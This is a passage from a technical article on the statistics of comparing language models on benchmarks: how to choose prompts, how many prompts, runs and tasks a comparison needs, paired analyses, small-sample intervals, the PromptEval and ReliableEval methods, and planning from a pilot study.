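lmgame-Bench combines parts of the first two rules. Its models all play with the same text, but a search chooses that text for the best average score over the target models. This avoids an arbitrary hand-written prompt, but the choice still depends on which models take part, and a model released later has to play with a prompt that the designers selected for its predecessors.

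An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. Prompt 1 is the benchmark's standard prompt, and the scores contain no noise.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 | 66 | 74 | 70 |
| Model B | 62 | 71 | 77 | 77 | 70 |
| Mean of both | 66 | 72.5 | 71.5 | | |

A leads by 8 points with the standard prompt, but B leads by 3 when each model gets its best prompt. Both average 70 over all prompts. lmgame-Bench's rule selects prompt 2, which has the highest mean, and A leads by 3 on it. More runs can't settle this disagreement, because each rule measures something different. B is the better choice for a developer who can use prompt 3, and A for one who must keep prompt 2.

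### What to publish about the search

Aali and colleagues warn that results like theirs could encourage developers to tune prompts for leaderboards. They suggest standardising the kinds of prompt allowed, reporting search budgets or summarising scores over several prompts. For a reader to judge an optimised score, a benchmark would need to publish:

- the starting prompt, the final prompt for each model, and the score with both
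- the optimiser, its version and settings, and the optimiser model
- the number of candidates tried, and the model calls, tokens and money spent on each model
- the training, validation and test questions, or at least their identifiers, so that others can check for overlap
- the result of every repeated search, including those that the evaluator discarded

The HELM study meets much of this standard. It includes the number of trials and the dataset sizes, and its code is public. The most expensive search cost less than $10, so repeating the searches would have been affordable.

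Results should include failed searches, because leaving them out makes optimisation look more reliable than it is. MIPRO found no new prompt for Model A on MMLU, and Sadjoli and colleagues left that result out of their chart. When SIMBA finds no new prompt, it returns the original, so the model keeps its original score. A benchmark that optimises prompts for each model needs to state how it will score failed searches before the search begins.

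## Planning a comparison: how many prompts, runs and tasks

After choosing which prompts make a fair comparison, an evaluator still has to decide how many to use, how often to run each one and how many tasks to include. Each score is the sum of a model's mean, a prompt effect, a prompt-model interaction and run noise. An evaluator who knows the sizes of these parts can calculate the error of a comparison before running it.

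### Two models on the same prompts

Suppose models A and B take a benchmark with the same P prompts, and each model runs S times on each prompt. In any one pair of runs on the same prompt, the difference between their scores is:

difference = (A's mean − B's mean) + (A's interaction − B's interaction) + (A's run noise − B's run noise)

The prompt effect has disappeared because it adds the same number to both scores. The evaluator wants to know the first bracket, and the other two are errors. The variances of independent errors add up even when one error is subtracted from the other, so each bracket has twice the variance of a single model's error. Averaging over P prompts divides the interaction part by P, and averaging over all the runs divides the noise part by P × S:

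variance of the average difference = 2 × (interaction variance / P + run variance / (P × S))

The square root of this is the standard error of the difference. The table gives it for an interaction standard deviation of 2 points and a run standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Runs per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
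| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |

Ten runs on one prompt use as much compute as one run on each of ten prompts but leave more than twice the error. Even a thousand runs on one prompt would hardly reduce that error, because every run includes the same interaction with that prompt.

If each model had its own prompt, the prompt effect would not cancel. If that effect had a standard deviation of 3 points, one prompt per model and ten runs each would leave an error of 5.1 points, compared with 2.9 with a shared prompt.

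The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about, and that the two models' interactions with the prompts are unrelated. Models from the same family may respond similarly to prompts, which would make the error smaller. A developer who will only ever use one prompt can ignore the interaction and use the whole budget for runs.

New prompts also take work to write and check. If preparing a prompt takes as much effort as running both models on it h times, the design that reaches a given precision with the least total effort has √h × (run standard deviation / interaction standard deviation) runs per prompt. In the example above, the ratio of standard deviations is 0.75, so h = 16 gives 4 × 0.75 = 3 runs per prompt.

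### What earlier fields learned about seeds

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had similar problems with run-to-run noise, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarise that history. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues showed that randomness in the methods made reported improvements hard to interpret. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found comparisons based on a few runs per task unreliable, and recommended intervals and averages that a few extreme scores can't dominate. Bjarnason and colleagues add that researchers had started using so few runs because the benchmarks had become expensive, as agent benchmarks are today.

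More seeds solve only part of the problem. In the machine-learning benchmarks that Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) studied, the choice of data, the starting weights and the training settings all affected the result. Varying several of these at once gave a better estimate than repeating the experiment with most of them fixed. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) applies this idea to language models by changing the prompt template and the sampling settings from run to run.

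Spreading runs across several prompts makes the estimated difference between models more precise, even though the individual differences vary more. In the example with ten runs per model, single differences have a standard deviation of 2.1 points on one prompt and 3.5 points across ten prompts. Dividing by √10 gives apparent standard errors of 0.7 and 1.1. The ten-prompt figure matches the true error, but the true error with one prompt is 2.9, because the spread of runs on a single prompt leaves out the interaction between model and prompt.

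### How many runs on a fixed prompt

When the prompt is fixed, an evaluator may only need to decide how many runs to do. That number depends on the statistical power they want, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size.

With n runs per group and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the measured difference below the threshold half of the time. For a power of 80%, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80 in total. Solving δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) for n gives:

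runs per group = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues used this kind of calculation for their coding agents, with the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had measured.

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

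Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, detecting a one-point difference between two agents at the median standard deviation would take 36,000 attempts.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula treats σ as known. An evaluator who estimates σ from the same runs needs a t-test, which has a stricter threshold for small samples. For a difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, this raises the requirement from nine runs to ten. With only one run per group, the evaluator can't estimate σ from those runs and has to take it from earlier experiments.

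These figures also apply to one prompt in one harness, so a one-point lead found with 36 runs would say little about other prompts.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used nearly the same formula, with 16 in place of 15.7, for agents that improved a flight-delay program. Distinguishing the best of three harnesses from the worst would take about 39 runs of each with one model and 113 with another. They warn that these run counts are optimistic because they chose the widest gaps after seeing the results. An evaluator should instead plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

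For the two hand-written 2048 prompts in *lmgame-Bench*, the same formula gives the number of games needed to detect gaps of the observed size. The two prompts had different standard deviations, so σ² is the average of their variances. The last column gives the number of games needed to detect the reduction in the gap after optimisation. This number is much larger because the reduction is a small difference between two gaps, and all four averages contribute noise.

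| Model | Games played per prompt | Games needed to detect the gap | Games needed to detect its reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3 | 30 | about 330 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 50 | about 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 82 | about 1,140 |

Most of the measured gaps were no larger than noise alone would produce, so the true gaps may well be smaller. If they are half as large as measured, detecting them would take four times as many games. Using the same random seed for the tiles with both prompts would probably reduce the noise only slightly, because once the boards differ, the same random number puts the next tile in a different place.

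An evaluator who optimises a separate prompt for each model has to decide how many searches to do, as well as how many runs. In the MAGE experiments, the accuracy of prompts from repeated GEPA searches had a standard deviation of 7 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two models would take about 31 searches for each model.

### How many tasks

Many benchmark questions are hard for both models being compared, so Miller recommends comparing their scores question by question. This cancels the shared difficulty, just as using the same prompts for both models cancels the shared prompt effect.

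Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions. Both are right on 250, only A is right on 60, only B is right on 40, and both are wrong on 150. A scores 62% and B 58%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference, so A's 4-point lead is only 1.3 standard errors. In a paired analysis, each question scores 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is 2.0 points, so the same lead is 2.0 standard errors.

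Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. With 80% power at the 5% level, and K answers from each model to every question, it is:

questions needed = 7.85 × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies across questions. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer from models A and B. The evaluator can estimate all three from earlier results with several answers per question.

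Miller's example assumes that each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, and that the answers contain no noise. Miller concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω². These assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, so 727 questions would be enough. Comparing less correlated models would take more questions, so 1,000 is still a reasonable target.

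More answers per question help only up to a point. The same evenly spread success rates give an average answer variance of 1/6. With that variance and the corrected value of ω², the smallest detectable difference on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 points with ten. It would still be 5.7 points with unlimited answers, because 198 questions are a small sample of all the questions the designers could have asked. For models that answer immediately with a single letter, an evaluator can get the benefit of unlimited answers from one call per question by using the probability of the correct letter as the score.

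The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to what NIST calls generalized accuracy, where it increases the variance by ω² divided by the number of tasks. With ω² = 1/12 and 500 tasks, the error of the ten-prompt comparison above rises from 1.1 to 1.7 points.

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when accounting for the shared passages.

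*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether an evaluator can predict this effect. Under the textbook formula, drawing V problems from each source instead of one multiplies the standard deviation of a score by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation, calculated between sources instead of between questions.

GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. A small Qwen model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. With an estimated ρ of 0.74, the formula predicts a ratio of 2.8 between the two standard deviations, but Qiu measured 3.5 on templates kept out of the estimate. The measured ratio was higher because 100 templates are a large share of those available, which makes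 the 100-template score unusually steady. A formula that allows for this predicted the ratio almost exactly.

The effect is much weaker on SWE-Bench-Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks, 20 from each of two projects, give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Much of this loss arises because some projects have harder tasks than others. The loss would probably be smaller in a paired comparison, since both agents face the same hard projects. Qiu could predict the typical loss from the published results of ten other agents, and nearly as well from those of three, so planning this part of an evaluation need not require new runs.

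### Small samples

The usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised benchmarks have too few questions for this. They simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

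If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, for example, the standard error is zero and the interval based on it runs from 100% to 100%. The alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend include the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100%, and a Bayesian interval that initially assumes all accuracies are equally likely, which gives almost the same range. Both take one or two lines of code.

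At 100 questions, the shortfall is modest, and ignoring prompt variance is a bigger problem, but the shortfall can still matter when a result is borderline. In the example with 500 questions, only the 100 that exactly one model got right affect the comparison, and model A got 60 of those right. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.046, just below the 5% threshold. The exact p-value, which is the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin split 60 to 40 or more unevenly in either direction, is 0.057, just above it.

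### Estimating scores over many prompts

Testing every model with a hundred prompts takes a lot of computation, even for question-answering. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, which estimates a model's score with every prompt in a set from a small fraction of the possible tests. PromptEval uses a method from school examinations, where examiners compare pupils who answered different questions by estimating how hard each question is.

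PromptEval first chooses random pairs of prompt and question, so that each prompt and each question comes up about equally often. It runs the model on those pairs and grades the answers. It then fits this formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ measures how well the prompt works and β measures how hard the question is. With θ = 1 and β = 0, the probability of a correct answer is 0.73. More complex versions estimate θ from features of the prompt's text, so that results for one prompt help estimate θ for similar prompts.

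Finally, PromptEval combines real grades with predictions. Suppose a model has answered 4 of 100 questions with a certain prompt and got 3 right, and the formula predicts an average of 60% on the other 96. The estimated score is (3 + 0.60 × 96)/100, or 60.6%, whereas the four real answers alone would give 75%. Repeating this for every prompt produces a distribution of scores, whose median describes a typical prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th for an inexperienced user.

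On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates with about as much computation as two ordinary runs. Its estimate of the median was often accurate after 200 answers, but estimating the extremes took more. In the full data from 15 open models, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically around 10 points within a single subject, but much smaller over all 57 subjects together. Over all subjects, Llama-3-70B-Instruct consistently came first, whichever template was used.

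The formula assumes that a good prompt helps with every question to a similar degree. The p1 experiments on AIME suggest this assumption can fail, since prompts that helped with some problems hurt on others. When it fails, the predictions for untested pairs will be less reliable.

An evaluator who only needs the average over prompts can skip the formula and assign each question a random prompt, using the same assignment for both models. In the earlier example, a single run of each model has an error of 2.3 points with ten prompts, each covering a tenth of the questions, compared with 3.5 points with one prompt for all the questions. Both designs require the same number of model responses. The error calculation also assumes that a prompt has similar effects on different questions.

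Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, address a different question, which is how many prompts are enough. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error, such as 1 point, and how often the estimate may exceed it.
2. Define the set of allowed prompts, by varying the instructions, the order and labels of the options, and so on.
3. Run a reference model, preferably a cheap one, with 100 random prompts. Draw many subsets of each size and find the smallest size at which nearly all the subsets have an average within 1 point of the average over all 100.
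4. Test every model with that number of prompts and report the whole distribution.

The number of prompts needed varies a lot between models. On MMLU, the standard deviation across prompts was below 1 point for one of the five models tested and 5.6 points for another. If scores are roughly normal, getting within 1 point of the true average 95% of the time takes two or three prompts at a standard deviation of 0.7 points and about 120 at 5.6. An estimate based on a model whose scores vary little would therefore be far too low for one whose scores vary a lot. Lior and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave a safe upper limit on the number needed for a larger one, but this may not hold for models from other developers.

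Step 3 also limits the recipe's answer to at most 100 prompts, because a subset of all 100 always has exactly the same average as the full set. The recipe underestimates the number needed well before it reaches that limit. For the model with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, it would return about 55 prompts, although about 120 are necessary.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes the same flaw in a rule for choosing the number of runs: stop once the running average stays close to the final average. The two averages are identical after the last run, so the rule is always satisfied eventually, however noisy the results are.

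Neither PromptEval nor ReliableEval was developed on agents. Maia Polo and colleagues used question-answering benchmarks and a test of judge models, and Lior and colleagues used MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Applying ReliableEval to SWE-Bench-Verified would take 50,000 attempts by the reference model alone, nearly as many as Bjarnason and colleagues made in their whole study. PromptEval would take fewer attempts because it samples prompt-task pairs, but an agent's result on one pair is noisier, and someone would have to check whether PromptEval's formula fits long tasks. Both methods estimate the scores of single models. A comparison of models on the same prompts may need fewer prompts, because the effect a prompt has on all the models cancels out.

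### From a pilot to a report

A pilot is a small trial that measures the variances before the main comparison. Suppose an evaluator runs two models three times on each of five prompts, for 30 runs. Model A's average leads on the five prompts are 1, 6, −1, 4 and 5 points, a mean of 3. The runs on each prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

The variance of the five leads is 8.5, which includes run noise. Each lead is the difference between two averages of three runs, so the noise contributes 2 × 1.5²/3, or 1.5. The remaining 7.0 is twice the interaction variance, so the interaction standard deviation is about 1.9 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, as it did for the 2048 prompts, the best estimate is zero.

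The standard error of the mean lead is √(8.5/5), or 1.3 points. With only five prompts the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6, so the pilot doesn't settle which model is better. To detect a 2-point difference with 80% power, the main comparison needs:

prompts needed = 7.85 × (2 × interaction variance + 2 × run variance / S) / δ²

With one run per prompt, the comparison needs 23 prompts, or 23 runs of each model. With three runs per prompt, it needs only 17 prompts but 51 runs of each model.

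Repeated runs matter more in some experiments. In the flight-delay experiment, replacing a model with a larger one raised the score by 0.0152 in a harness called pi, 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. After subtracting the noise, these gains imply that the interaction between harness and model has a standard deviation of about 0.0034, though three harnesses can give only a rough estimate. The run standard deviation was about three times as large, at 0.0104. In a single harness, run noise would therefore be the larger source of error up to about nine runs, and the interaction would be larger after that.

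A standard deviation estimated from the pilot's five prompts can also easily be off by a factor of two, and the 95% interval for the estimate of 17 prompts runs from 6 to almost 140. Qiu notes that medical researchers have the same difficulty with pilots for trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. A pilot with more prompts and fewer runs on each would estimate the interaction better with the same total number of runs. Published results from similar models can also help.

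*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot for choosing how many times to run each question, in which 100 random questions are answered ten times each. The evaluator compares the variance of answers to the same question with the variance between questions, then increases the number of answers per question until the noise left in each question's average is small compared with the differences between questions. Averages of ten answers are still somewhat noisy, which inflates the variance between questions, so the evaluator should subtract that noise from it.

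After the pilot, the evaluator should fix the number of prompts, runs and tasks before looking at further results. Adding runs until one model has a significant lead makes false positives more common, because each new look at the data is another chance for noise to cross the significance threshold. Both models should get the same prompts and tasks, in an interleaved order, so that a change in a hosted model or its server affects both.

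The main result to report is the difference between the models, with a standard error computed from the differences on individual prompts. Miller also recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups they come from and the correlation between the models' scores. The author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes questions about what the error bars cover and how the authors calculated them. For the example above, a complete answer would be "standard error over 23 prompts, one run each, fixed tasks".

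The report should also include failed runs. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* planned 627 outputs from 11 models, 19 prompts and three runs, but obtained only 557. A model that fails on a prompt once is likely to fail on it again, so the missing outputs slightly biased the remaining sample towards models that finish. Benchmark designers can avoid this by deciding before the first run whether to score a crash as zero or repeat the run.
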